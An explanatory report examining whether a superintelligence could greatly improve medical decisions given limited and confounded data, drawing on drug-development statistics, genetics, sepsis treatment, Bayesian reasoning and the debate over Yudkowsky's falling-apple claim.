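# Whether superintelligence could make much better decisions in medicine and other fields full of uncertainty

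## The question, the terms and how medicine learns what works

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that reasons far better than the best humans in nearly every field. People disagree about how much it could improve medicine. A doctor's decision depends partly on the doctor's reasoning and partly on facts about the patient's body that nobody may have observed. A superintelligence would reason better, but it would still need the missing facts. Economists and ecologists face the same difficulty. Medicine is a good field in which to study it because doctors and drug companies have kept unusually thorough records of which ideas worked in people and which failed.

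### The dispute of November 2026

The question reached a wide public when Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, prepared to sell its shares on the stock market. In a video for investors released on 10 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, said it was impossible to cure cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness in ten years, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Can AI cure cancer?* Doctors and a biotechnology executive also objected. Shrivastav, in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*, reports that sceptics in the drug industry and medicine argue that AI cannot bypass drug development, clinical trials and regulatory approval. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI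 companies, wrote in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (2026) that cancer is more than one disease and will take more than a decade to eradicate.

Amodei and his colleagues have also made more careful forecasts than the one in the video. Anthropic's seven co-founders told investors in a letter that AI would greatly speed up biology and medicine, "potentially" curing major diseases. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) describes an October 2024 essay in which Amodei made his timeline conditional on powerful AI arriving and described a different goal for each disease. On the day the shares began trading, he predicted that powerful AI, working with people, could fit a century of scientific and medical progress into ten years.

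These forecasts differ in how much they predict and by when. A century's worth of progress might still leave some cancers incurable, whereas calling a disease a relic of the past means that hardly anyone has it. A decade that starts when powerful AI arrives may also end later than one that started in November 2026. None of the forecasts is evidence that what it predicts will happen, and the video deserves the least weight because it was made to sell shares.

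Vas Narasimhan, a physician who runs the Swiss drug maker Novartis and joined Anthropic's board in 2026 (Novartis, *Vasant Narasimhan*), rejects the forecast of a cure for cancer in five to ten years. His reason, as reported in Chinese by 赵 (2026) in *诺华CEO质疑AI业界的治癌预期 称对缩短新药研发周期过于乐观*, is that people understand only about 5% of what goes on in the human body. He argues that AI models learn and predict much better in programming and language because people understand those fields much more fully. He disagrees with the AI industry about how long it will take to fill the gap in knowledge of the body.

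The 5% is probably best read as an expert's impression, because nobody has a list of everything the body does from which to calculate the share biologists have explained. Narasimhan also runs a business built around the present way of developing drugs, which might incline him to think it hard to replace. But he sits on Anthropic's board and uses AI throughout his company's research, so hostility to AI is not a plausible explanation of his view.

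### Two claims and four terms

Two more general claims underlie the argument about dates. The first, which developed in an exchange on an online forum, is that better reasoning does not by itself give better decisions where each possibility leads to many others. If many explanations fit the same observations, thinking harder about them may not show which explanation is true. The second is that cheap experimentation would remove this obstacle, because a system that can test its ideas quickly does not have to deduce the answer in advance.

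Someone could accept both, and think that a superintelligence with only today's medical literature would soon get stuck but that the same system with a good laboratory would not. The remaining disagreement is about whether a superintelligence could make experiments cheap, and whether the cheap experiments would be the ones that settle medical questions.

In this report, a **superintelligence** is still constrained by physics and can use only the information it can get. Without these limits the question would be trivial, because a system that already knew the state of every cell in a patient would hardly need to diagnose anything.

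An **uncertainty tree** is the branching set of states of the world and consequences of action that the evidence leaves open. Suppose a woman of sixty comes to a clinic short of breath, and the doctor is considering heart failure, lung disease, anaemia and a blood clot. If there are three possible treatments, and each might help, do nothing or cause harm, the tree has 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 paths. Each further unknown multiplies the number. Thirty independent yes-or-no facts about a patient allow 2³⁰ combinations, more than a billion. The count is only a rough guide to how hard the decision is, because many branches may be very unlikely and others may call for the same treatment.

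A **bit** is the information gained from a yes-or-no answer that halves a set of equally likely possibilities. One bit narrows eight equally likely diagnoses to four, and three bits narrow them to one. Picking out one possibility from *N* equally likely ones takes log₂ *N* bits, so 10 bits are enough for about a thousand possibilities, and 20 bits are enough for about a million.

Most questions in medicine yield less than a bit, because the answers are not equally likely. If a disease affects one patient in a hundred, a perfect test for it yields on average

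0.01 × log₂(1/0.01) + 0.99 × log₂(1/0.99) ≈ 0.08 bits.

The test result is nearly always what the doctor expected. The test may still be well worth doing, since the rare positive result could save a life. Bits measure how much an answer narrows the possibilities, not how much good it does.

A **bottleneck** is the step that limits the speed of a whole process. If a laboratory can design a thousand molecules a week but test only ten, designing two thousand will not give it any more results. Designing *better* molecules might, because the ten it tests would be more likely to work. Much of the dispute about AI and medicine is about where the bottleneck lies. The writer Ruxandra Teslo, for example, places it in trials on patients.

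### What it means to be effective in medicine

People who argue about whether AI will transform medicine often have different achievements in mind. The evidence for one may say little about another.

*Treating one patient well* means choosing among treatments that already exist. The doctor has the patient's history, an examination, some tests and whatever the profession has learned from earlier patients. Better reasoning can help without any new discovery, for instance when a doctor has overlooked a rare disease that a textbook describes. But the patient can do no better than the best existing treatment allows, so even a perfect diagnosis can't make an untreatable disease treatable.

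*Finding new treatments* raises that ceiling. It requires facts that no record yet contains, such as what a new molecule does in a human liver over two years.

*Improving a population's health* depends on much more than knowledge. Edward Jenner tested his smallpox vaccine in 1796, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. In between, people had to manufacture the vaccine, keep it usable in hot countries, pay for it and persuade others to take it. Cheap drugs for high blood pressure have existed for decades, but most people with the condition still do not have it under control.

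Amodei's forecast about relics of the past concerns whole populations. It will come true only if new treatments are found and then reach nearly everyone who needs them. Narasimhan's remarks, and most of the figures that drug companies publish, are about finding treatments. Amodei's forecast could fail even if a superintelligence treated individual patients very well.

### How medicine learns what works

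A new drug usually starts with a guess about a mechanism, for example that blocking a certain protein will slow a certain tumour. Researchers look for molecules that block the protein, test them on cells in dishes, and alter the promising ones to last in the body without poisoning it. Then they give the best candidates to animals, chiefly to find out which doses are dangerous. The cells and animals are laboratory models that stand in for patients. A model's *predictive validity* is how well its results agree with results in patients, and it varies a great deal from disease to disease.

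Drug trials in people normally come in three phases. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to a few dozen volunteers, often healthy, to learn what dose people tolerate and how the body handles it. In phase 2, they give it to patients with the disease, perhaps a few hundred, and look for signs that it works. Phase 3 is a large comparison with hundreds or thousands of patients, and a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration bases its decision mainly on the results. Companies and regulators keep watching for rare side effects after approval, because a harm that affects one patient in ten thousand will probably not show up in a trial of three thousand.

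The phase 3 comparison is usually a *randomised controlled trial*, an experiment that assigns patients to treatments by chance. Outside such trials, doctors do not choose treatments at random. If they tend to give a demanding new drug to their stronger patients, those patients will live longer on average even if the drug does nothing, and a researcher who compares hospital records could wrongly credit the drug. Random assignment in a large enough trial makes the two groups alike on average in age, severity of disease and even characteristics that nobody thought to measure, so a difference in outcome beyond what luck would produce is due to the treatment.

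A trial may need thousands of patients to detect a modest benefit. Suppose 10% of patients die within a year on the standard treatment and a new drug lowers this to 8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold of statistical significance, researchers need about 3,200 patients in each group. A drug that cut deaths from 10% to 5% would need only about 430 per group, because larger effects are easier to detect.

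Researchers must also decide in advance what to measure, which is called the trial's *endpoint*. Patients may care about survival or being able to live at home, but with a slow disease these outcomes can take years to observe. Researchers therefore often use a *surrogate endpoint*, a quicker measurement such as tumour size that stands in for the slow outcome. This saves time, but a drug may improve the surrogate without helping the patient.

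The whole process takes about 12 years on average by Narasimhan's figures, about four of them before the first human trial. MIT Technology Review puts human testing at about seven years, according to a summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The two accounts are roughly consistent if the regulator's review and other delays take up the remaining year. Cost estimates vary more, mainly because economists disagree about how to count failed drugs and the price of tying up money for a decade. Published estimates that include both commonly run from around one billion dollars to more than two billion for each approved drug.

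According to Narasimhan, 8% of the drugs that enter a first human trial eventually succeed, even though all of them have already passed every laboratory and animal test their makers thought necessary. If the three phases were equally hard and nothing failed afterwards, this success rate would mean that 43% of the drugs entering each phase passed it. In practice, phase 2 is the hardest, and it usually gives researchers their first serious evidence on whether the original guess about the mechanism holds in patients.

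AI has so far saved the most time before human trials begin. Ya Libnan's *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says* (2026) reports that top scientists at seven large drug companies, including Eli Lilly, AstraZeneca and GSK, say AI has cut the time needed to produce new molecules and move them into the clinic by as much as half. Narasimhan likewise says it saves up to two of the first four years. These are companies' accounts of their own work, but they agree.

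赵 reported that Narasimhan expects AI to cut the average from 12 years to eight over the next ten years, and that he hopes the success rate will rise from 8% to 12%. At the higher success rate, companies would have to put about eight drugs into human trials for each success, instead of twelve or thirteen. The saving in time is harder to get. Even if AI eliminated the four years before human trials, the average would only just reach eight, so any realistic route to his forecast also has to shorten the trials or the review.

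Narasimhan thinks regulators might relax their requirements for trials if researchers could convince them that they can confidently predict how a drug will behave in the human body. For now, he thinks companies will still have to test their compounds in animals and then in people.

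## The argument that too many possibilities fit the evidence

Narasimhan is cautious because people understand so little of the body. A more general argument reaches a similar conclusion without any estimate of how much biologists know. It starts from the number of explanations that fit a typical set of medical observations.

### Sherlock Holmes and the rival explanations

The argument came up in the forum exchange after one participant half-remembered a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI. The participant recalled him saying that a superintelligence would need very few experiments, or none, to discover most of what people have painstakingly learned about the universe. Yudkowsky has written something similar, that a superintelligence shown webcam footage of a falling apple would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. The participant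 doubted the claim because many observations only repeat what an observer already knows, and some of the useful ones are expensive to get.

Someone else replied that Yudkowsky was probably wrong. Greater intelligence allows deeper analysis and sometimes makes it possible to find the right action from less data. But with thousands of variables and limited, noisy data, as is usual in medicine, a superintelligence would very likely be "almost as stymied as humans".

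The reply used Sherlock Holmes as an illustration. Holmes notices a certain pipe tobacco and some footprints, and deduces what happened. He is right because the author wrote the story that way. In real life, thousands of other events could have left the same tobacco and footprints. A human detective may settle on one explanation and never think of the rest. A superintelligence could keep thousands of explanations in mind, but it still wouldn't know which one was true.

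This participant also conceded that a superintelligence could analyse far more data than any person and work out which experiments would best distinguish between the remaining explanations. It might then solve medical problems faster than people can. So the argument is about how much reasoning can achieve with the existing evidence, and someone who accepts it can still expect fast progress once experiments begin.

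### The argument in five premises

The reasoning can be set out like this:

1. Many variables affect whether a person falls ill and whether a treatment works.
2. The data about those variables are few and noisy.
3. Many hypotheses therefore survive, in the sense that they fit the data.
4. Reasoning can rank the surviving hypotheses but cannot tell which one is true.
5. Good decisions require knowing which one is true.

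If all the premises are true, a superintelligence without new evidence would make decisions only slightly better than ours. Nobody in the exchange stated the fifth premise, but the conclusion depends on it, because a superintelligence that could not identify the true explanation might still choose better treatments than a doctor.

### How many possibilities there are

Suppose a drug's effect could depend on all thirty of the yes-or-no facts in the earlier example, with their 1.07 billion combinations, so that a change in any one fact might turn a benefit into a harm. Researchers would have to learn the effect separately for every combination. A disease that affects 1% of the world's eight billion people has about 80 million patients. If all combinations were equally common, there would be about one patient for every thirteen combinations. Even complete records on every living patient would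 leave most combinations unobserved. No amount of reasoning could fill the gap, because in this example the effect in one combination can't be predicted from the effects in others.

The body is probably not like this. If most factors make no difference, a condition known as *sparsity*, the count falls enormously. Suppose that 1,000 factors might matter and exactly three of them do. The number of possible sets of three is

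(1,000 × 999 × 998) ÷ 6 = 166,167,000.

Identifying which three of the 1,000 factors matter takes about 27 bits. Those three factors can be present or absent in eight combinations, and recording whether the drug helps in each takes eight more bits, which reduces the whole problem to about 35 bits. If any subset of the 1,000 factors might matter, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets, and identifying the right one takes 1,000 bits.

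These bits come from clean answers, which medical data seldom give. If a researcher tests all 1,000 factors at the usual 5% threshold of statistical significance, chance alone will flag about 50 that do nothing, mixed in with the three real ones. A stricter threshold removes the false alarms but requires many more patients. Geneticists test far more than 1,000 factors at once, so they have had to be very strict. They normally accept a link between a piece of DNA and a disease only if chance would produce one that strong fewer than five times in a hundred million, and only if it appears again in a separate group of people (Price, Spencer and Donnelly, 2015, *Progress and promise in understanding the genetic basis of common diseases*).

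### Whether common diseases have few causes or many

Genetics is a good place to look for sparsity because geneticists can examine the same spots in the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people and count how many are linked to a disease. A *variant* is a difference between people at one of these spots. *Extreme Polygenicity of Complex Traits Is Explained by Negative Selection* (O'Connor, Schoech and colleagues, 2019) estimates how many common variants contribute to 33 diseases and other traits, using a measure that gives little weight to variants with tiny effects. For example, if four variants account for two-thirds of the inherited differences in a trait and 96 others share the remaining third, the measure is about nine. The estimates were about ten for red hair, 700 for type 2 diabetes, 800 for Alzheimer's disease and 13,800 for schizophrenia.

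These numbers are far from three in a thousand. Picking out 700 variants from a million takes more than 8,000 bits, and picking out 13,800 takes more than 100,000. According to *Simple scaling laws control the genetic architectures of human complex traits* (Simons, Mostafavi and colleagues, 2025), roughly 10,000 variants influence even a measurement as simple as the level of a typical molecule in the blood, and 100,000 or more influence height. Few traits seem to fall between those that come from a single gene and those that come from a great many. *Principled measures and estimates of trait polygenicity* (2026) covers 36 traits and reports a lack of any in that wide gap. The assumption that only a few variants matter fits a single-gene disease such as cystic fibrosis, but not the inherited risk of most common diseases.

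Small effects also take more data to detect, so a study that is large by medical standards can be small for a disease with thousands of causes, such as schizophrenia. Price and colleagues describe a study of about 34,000 people with schizophrenia and 46,000 without it. It found 108 regions of DNA linked to the disease, which together explained only 3% of the differences in risk between people.

Having thousands of causes is less of an obstacle if their effects add up. Describing thirty factors that each raise or lower the risk by a fixed amount takes 30 numbers, whereas describing thirty that interact in every possible way takes about a billion. Price and colleagues found limited evidence that genetic variants interact, though most of the studies they reviewed had looked only for effects that add up. Simons and colleagues fitted one model to 95 traits and found that two numbers accounted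 for most of the differences between the traits: how many places in the DNA can affect the trait, and how much each contributes on average. A superintelligence could use regularities like these to predict how many variants of each strength to expect, but they would not show which variants those are.

Some patients' cases may also be simpler than their disease is in general. Souaiaia, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 74 measurable traits in *Distinct genetic architecture in the tails of complex traits* and found that the usual pattern of many common variants often does not hold in people with very high or very low values. Rare variants with large effects are one possible reason. If a patient carries one, it might account for most of what a doctor needs to explain.

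The biggest weakness in the first premise is that it conflates predicting who will get a disease with treating it. Statins, among the most widely used drugs in the world, lower LDL cholesterol, the kind that builds up in arteries. They do this by blocking an enzyme that the body makes from a gene called *HMGCR*. Variants in and around this gene explain only 0.4% of the differences in LDL cholesterol between people, according to *Predicting the effect of statins on cancer risk using genetic variants*. Someone looking for the main causes of high cholesterol might well have overlooked this gene. But a drug can change an enzyme's activity much more than a common variant does, as Price and colleagues point out, so a gene that explains very little of the variation can still be an excellent target.

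O'Connor and colleagues think this situation is common. If a variant badly disrupts an important gene, natural selection tends to remove it before it spreads. The variants that become common have small effects and lie mostly in less important places, so a disease can appear to have thousands of similar causes even when relatively few genes are critical to it. They found that inherited differences are about four times more evenly spread among common variants than among less common ones, on which selection has had less time to act or has acted more strongly. This evidence is indirect, but statins and several diabetes drugs fit the same pattern.

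This does not mean that a superintelligence could find the critical genes just by thinking. *PCSK9* is another gene that affects cholesterol. Felici, Chen and colleagues (2026) recount in *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales* that researchers noticed it by studying a French family with very high cholesterol, and later found that some African Americans with very low cholesterol carried a broken copy. In one group of Black participants, 2.6% had a variant that disables the gene. On average it lowered LDL cholesterol by 28% and the risk of coronary heart disease by 88%, according to *Unique roles of rare variants in the genetics of complex diseases*. Drug makers then copied the effect with an antibody, which reduced heart attacks and similar events in a randomised controlled trial. The opportunity had existed all along, but people needed unusual families and blood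 test results to see it.

Evidence of this kind improves a drug's odds of success but doesn't guarantee it. Felici and colleagues cite an analysis in which drugs aimed at genetically supported targets were 2.6 times as likely to succeed as other drugs. If 8% of all drugs that enter human trials succeed, as Narasimhan says, at most about 21% of those with genetically supported targets do.

### Ranking explanations without settling between them

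Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows what reasoning can do with a fixed set of observations. For two explanations A and B,

odds of A against B afterwards = odds beforehand × (probability of the observations if A is true ÷ probability of the observations if B is true).

If both explanations make the observations equally probable, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same, even if a superintelligence does the calculation perfectly.

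A superintelligence might have good reason to prefer one explanation before seeing the evidence. In physics, simplicity is one such reason. General relativity can be written in a few lines of mathematics, and not many theories that short also fit footage of a falling apple, which is part of why Yudkowsky's example is plausible. Simplicity helps doctors less. Heart failure is not a simpler explanation of breathlessness than a blood clot, and elderly patients often have two or three diseases at once.

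However, thousands of rival explanations need not mean much doubt about which is right. If one explanation has a probability of 90% and a thousand others share the remaining 10% equally, identifying the right one would take about 1.5 bits of information on average. If all 1,001 were equally likely, it would take about 10 bits. Holmes could therefore be right most of the time even though his clues fit many other stories. The problem is harder when several plausible explanations are almost equally likely.

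Ties like this are common in genetics. Hautakangas, Kartau and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-mapping a genome-wide meta-analysis of 98,374 migraine cases*, combined data on 967,534 people and found 122 regions of DNA linked to migraine. They then tried to work out which variants in those regions were responsible, which is hard because people inherit neighbouring variants together. If nearly everyone who has one variant also has the four beside it, all five will be about equally common among people with migraine, whichever one is responsible.

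The researchers produced 181 sets of candidates. They narrowed 35 of these to five variants or fewer, but only seven individual variants reached a probability above 90%. Their method already applies Bayes' rule to the data, so a superintelligence given only the same data would probably produce much the same ranking. It might do better if it knew more about what each variant does inside a cell.

When several explanations fit the evidence equally well, a different kind of data can distinguish between them where more of the same data would not. Neighbouring genetic variants that occur together in people of European ancestry may occur separately in people of African ancestry, so Price and colleagues recommend studying several populations. *Diversity and scale* describes such an analysis of American military veterans, which identified 57,601 genetic signals across 936 traits. More than 15,000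 pairings of a variant with a trait reached a probability above 95% in at least one population. A superintelligence might also notice that two explanations that seem to fit equally well make different predictions about something a hospital has already recorded, though it is unclear how often old records could help in this way.

*The Structure of Opacity* (2025), an essay on what a superintelligence could not work out, calls a question data-limited when many different histories would have left the same evidence, or when nobody measured the relevant facts. It accepts that a superintelligence would infer more from the evidence than people can. It also suggests that a superintelligence could find interventions that work across many possible futures. If so, it would not always need to know which of the possibilities is true.

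### Choosing well without knowing the truth

Doctors who treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, often choose a good treatment without ever learning the cause. Many kinds of bacteria can be responsible. To identify them, a laboratory tries to grow them from the patient's blood, which usually takes a day or more. This succeeds in only about 10–20% of unselected patients, though more often in the sickest, according to *Hour-1 Sepsis Bundle*, a review by De Pascale, Cutuli and colleagues (2026). Under the 2026 international guidelines, which the review covers, doctors should immediately give patients in septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, a broad-spectrum antibiotic. Such a drug kills many kinds of bacteria, so the patient may recover without anyone identifying the kind responsible.

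Decision theorists measure how much it would help to know more. The *value of information* is the result a decision-maker can expect after learning something and then choosing the best action, minus the result to expect from the best action now. For a perfect test,

value of information = average over the possible truths of (result of the best action for that truth) − result of the best single action without the test.

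Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patient has bacterium A with a probability of 60%, B with 30% and C with 10%. A broad drug gives an 80% chance of survival whichever it is. There is also a narrow drug for each bacterium, which gives an 82% chance if it matches and 50% if it does not. Without a test, the best narrow drug is the one for A, and the patient's chance with it is

0.6 × 82% + 0.4 × 50% = 69.2%.

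The broad drug is clearly better, with an 80% chance of survival. A perfect, instant test would supply about 1.3 bits of information and let the doctor match the drug to the bacterium, raising the chance of survival by two percentage points, to 82%. If waiting for the result would reduce that chance by more than two points, the doctor should treat first.

The value of waiting varies from patient to patient. When sepsis is only a possibility and the patient is not in shock, the guidelines allow up to three hours for a quick investigation before antibiotics. Such a patient is in less immediate danger and may have no infection, in which case antibiotics would bring side effects and no benefit. The guidelines also advise taking blood for the laboratory before the first dose if that causes no serious delay, because antibiotics can destroy the evidence of what the doctor is treating. De Pascale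 and colleagues cite a study in which 31.4% of samples taken before antibiotics grew bacteria, compared with 19.4% of those taken afterwards.

Broad treatment also has drawbacks. *Development Process of a Clinical Decision Support System for Empiric Antibiotic Therapies* notes that drugs covering a wider range of bacteria are more likely to succeed, but that they cause various side effects and help bacteria become resistant, which may harm other patients later. CHEST Physician's *Updated sepsis guidelines balance rapid treatment initiation antibiotic stewardship* reports that Hallie Prescott, who helped write the 2026 guidelines, said these drugs also damage healthy gut bacteria and that doctors should cover the likely organisms and leave out the unlikely ones. A doctor who follows her advice has to rank the possible organisms by likelihood but doesn't have to identify the right one.

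A superintelligence could therefore improve decisions even if it could only rank the possibilities. The fifth premise, that good decisions require knowing the truth, is false as a general rule.

### When the best treatments conflict

The sepsis example depends on a drug that works in nearly every branch. Suppose instead that a patient has one of two diseases, each equally likely, and that each disease has its own drug. The right drug gives a 90% chance of recovery, and the wrong one does harm and leaves only 20%. Without treatment the chance is 60%. A doctor who picks a drug at random gives the patient

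0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 20% = 55%,

so it is better to do nothing. There is an excellent drug for either disease, and the patient gets neither. A perfect test would raise the chance from 60% to 90%. It supplies a single bit, fewer than the test for bacteria did, but its value is 30 percentage points instead of two.

Better reasoning would still help somewhat. Suppose a superintelligence noticed clues in the patient's history that doctors had missed, and correctly judged one of the diseases to be 70% likely. It would choose the drug for that disease, and the patient's chance would be 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 20% = 69%. That is nine points better than doing nothing, but 21 points short of what the test would achieve. Without such clues, the superintelligence could do no better than the 60% that anyone could achieve by doing nothing, because a drug is worth giving only if the patient is more than about 57%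 likely to have the disease it treats.

Stroke is a real example of this kind of conflict. Most strokes come from a blood clot in the brain, which a drug can dissolve, but some come from bleeding, and the same drug can make the bleeding fatal. The symptoms can look alike at the bedside, so doctors scan the patient's head, which takes a few minutes, instead of trying to reason out the cause.

The deciding fact may also be a single gene, as it is for several drugs that Felici and colleagues list. People with a certain immune gene are prone to a dangerous reaction to abacavir, an HIV drug, and other immune genes carry a similar risk with carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug. Codeine can be toxic in people whose bodies process it unusually fast. A patient's DNA differs from other people's in millions of places, but in these cases one gene is enough to make an otherwise good drug a bad choice. Testing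 for the gene is easy once researchers know which one it is, but before that, doctors could not tell by reasoning alone which patients had it.

Drugs that block TNF, a protein involved in inflammation, relieve ankylosing spondylitis, in which the immune system inflames the spine. In a clinical trial, they made multiple sclerosis relapses more frequent, although it had been reasonable to hope they would help, since multiple sclerosis is also a disease of the immune system. Price and colleagues point out that a variant in a gene for one of TNF's receptors likewise lowers the risk of ankylosing spondylitis and raises the risk of multiple sclerosis. A superintelligence that had this genetic finding before the trial might have predicted the harm, but it would have had much less reason to predict it from only the general theory that both diseases involve inflammation.

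### Which premises carry the weight

The number of variables supports the argument less than the Holmes example suggests. Common diseases have thousands of causes, but doctors may need to act on only a few of them, and many of the rival explanations are improbable or call for the same treatment. The argument depends much more on the fourth premise, that reasoning cannot break the ties that remain, and on a narrower version of the fifth, that in some important decisions the best action differs between the tied explanations and a wrong choice does harm. Both must hold at once. If either of two bacteria could be causing an infection and the same antibiotic kills both, failing to tell them apart does the patient almost no harm.

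They hold at the same time more often in the search for new drugs than in the treatment of patients with existing ones. A doctor can often use a treatment that previous trials have shown to work in a broad group of patients. There is no such option for an untested molecule, which might help, do nothing or cause harm. If most candidates fail in people, the only choice that is safe in all three cases is not to give the molecule, which protects patients from bad drugs but doesn't produce a good one.

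## What can be learned from data already collected

Yudkowsky's remark about the falling apple comes from a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008), which makes an unusually bold case for reasoning from very little data. It is set in a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is as able as Einstein. Stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, in a pattern aimed at Earth. The flickering lasts a month and a half and gives people 4,194,304 bits. They work out that the bits form a picture, and later that it is probably a flat view of objects in five-dimensional space. More pictures arrive at ten-year intervals, and by the fifth, people can predict the picture almost exactly.

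Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his observations very inefficiently. He accepts that one more bit of data cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and that it reveals nothing about a quantity with which it has no correlation. But he thinks these limits allow far more than people achieve. He therefore claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its favourite theory.

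Counting bits makes the claim look possible. A colour frame of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, contains about 7.4 million bits, so three frames contain about 22 million. The equations of general relativity would probably fit into a few thousand bits.

However, one detail of Yudkowsky's story counts against its moral, because even his civilisation of brilliant people needs new data to choose between two theories. After years of studying the first picture, they still can't tell whether it comes from the five-dimensional space or from a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. They reject the grid only when the second picture arrives and does not fit it.

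### What three frames leave open

A computational physicist who writes as titotal answered the apple claim in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). titotal agrees that the first few frames would teach a superintelligence a great deal. It could infer from the shifting patterns on the apple that the apple is a solid three-dimensional object, and it could guess from three frames that the apple is speeding up. But each further frame adds less, because most of it repeats earlier frames. Even a photograph with hundreds of millions of pixels can contain almost no information if it was taken with the lens cap on.

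Many laws are consistent with footage of an apple speeding up as it falls. The ground might pull on every object with a constant force, or the camera might be inside an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation, that masses attract each other, requires an enormous unseen mass below the picture. Two apples attract each other too weakly for footage to show it, so a video of them falling side by side would seem to count against his explanation. According to titotal's calculation, the force between them is a few trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. To measure such a force in the eighteenth century, Henry Cavendish had to build special equipment and shield it from moving air.

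The difference between Newton's theory and Einstein's is even harder to see. Near the end of the post, titotal revealed that its pictures of an apple and some grass came from computer graphics programs that contained neither theory. A superintelligence that deduced general relativity from those pictures would have been wrong about what produced them.

Several readers replied that the footage would not favour Newton's theory either. Both theories predict practically the same fall, so the choice between them depends on which is simpler, and a mind familiar with the mathematics of curved space might find Einstein's as simple as Newton's. titotal conceded that someone who knew what Einstein knew about light and electricity could call general relativity the simpler theory. The three frames do not contain that knowledge. Other readers suggested getting it from the shadows and the water drops on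 the apple, but a webcam records only three broad bands of colour, which is much less detail than a physicist would want.

Another reader pointed out that a theory of the footage has to explain gravity and also why there is a camera, a planet and an apple. That second part is probably much longer than the laws of physics, so a system looking for the shortest complete explanation might accept stranger laws if they made the rest simpler.

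Yudkowsky's example fails as a claim about what three frames could establish. It holds if "considering" general relativity means only having it on a very long list of hypotheses, but that would not help anyone decide anything.

This matters less for a real system, which would not start with three frames. Language models already learn from a large share of what people have written, including physics textbooks, and titotal accepts that a real AI would be far less constrained than the imaginary one. The important question for medicine is whether a superintelligence that had read everything could find answers that people have overlooked.

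### Einstein and the orbit of Mercury

Einstein did roughly this in physics. Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, by about a hundredth of a degree per century. General relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, accounted for the difference. Four years later, Frank Dyson and Arthur Eddington tested the theory on new data by photographing stars near the sun during an eclipse, and found that the sun bent the stars' light as Einstein had predicted.

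In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that careful thinkers could tell that Einstein was right before the eclipse, because his theory already explained Mercury's orbit. Scientists give a theory less credit for explaining old data because people are good at adjusting theories to fit results they already know. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a better reasoner would not need this rule and often would not have to wait for a new test.

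They are probably right about Einstein. His theory had no adjustable number he could have tuned to match Mercury, so the close agreement would have been a remarkable coincidence if the theory were false. The main rival explanation was an undiscovered planet near the sun. Astronomers had good reason to take it seriously, since they had found Neptune in 1846 by assuming that an unseen planet was disturbing Uranus. But they could give an unseen planet whatever mass and orbit fit the data, so the fit was much weaker evidence for it.

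Most explanations in medicine, like the unseen planet, fit many possible results. The theory that a drug prevents heart attacks by reducing inflammation fits whether the drug prevents 5% of them or 30%. Einstein also relied on records of Mercury's position that astronomers had collected over generations. Some questions in biology have similarly good records. For example, the AI system AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of proteins from shapes that researchers had already measured. But nobody has recorded the facts needed to answer many medical questions.

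### When more of the same data cannot help

Statisticians call a question *identifiable* from a certain kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would settle it. This requires each possible answer to produce a different pattern in the data. If two answers give every possible set of observations the same probability, more observations won't change the odds between them. For example, if someone knows only that two numbers add up to ten, hearing the total again or more precisely will never reveal the two numbers.

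Suppose that 10% of the people who take a certain drug die within five years, compared with 20% of those who do not. The drug may halve the risk of death, or it may do nothing and healthier people may be more likely to take it. The table shows both explanations for 8,000 people, half of whom take the drug. In the second, strong people have a 5% risk of death and frail people have a 25% risk.

| Explanation | Deaths among 4,000 who take the drug | Deaths among 4,000 who do not | Death rates with and without the drug if chance decided who took it |
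|---|---|---|---|
| The drug halves deaths, and both groups are equally healthy | 4,000 × 10% = 400 | 4,000 × 20% = 800 | 10% and 20% |
| The drug does nothing, and healthier people take it | 3,000 × 5% + 1,000 × 25% = 400 | 1,000 × 5% + 3,000 × 25% = 800 | 15% and 15% |

The records are identical in the two cases. With 4,000 people in each group, chance makes the 10% death rate uncertain by about 0.9 percentage points either way. With four million, the uncertainty would be only 0.03 points, but a researcher still would not know whether the drug works. It might even be harmful. If the people who take the drug would have had an 8% risk of death without it, it has raised their risk to 10%.

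This problem is called *confounding*. A confounder is something, such as frailty, that affects both whether patients get a treatment and what happens to them. The last column of the table shows how a randomised controlled trial would separate the two explanations.

If doctors had recorded who was frail, a superintelligence could compare frail people who took the drug with frail people who did not, and do the same for strong people. If nobody had recorded frailty, the superintelligence might infer it from missed appointments or remarks in the doctors' notes. It could also check whether the drug seems to prevent deaths that it could not affect, such as those of passengers in car crashes. If so, the people who take the drug probably differ in other ways from those who don't.

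These methods may reveal confounding, but they can't prove that none remains. *Inclusion of nonrandomized studies of interventions in systematic reviews of interventions*, a guidance paper from a US government health agency, notes that traditional adjustment methods assume that researchers know all the confounders and have measured them properly. Researchers can't confirm this assumption from the death records, because the records don't contain unmeasured confounders.

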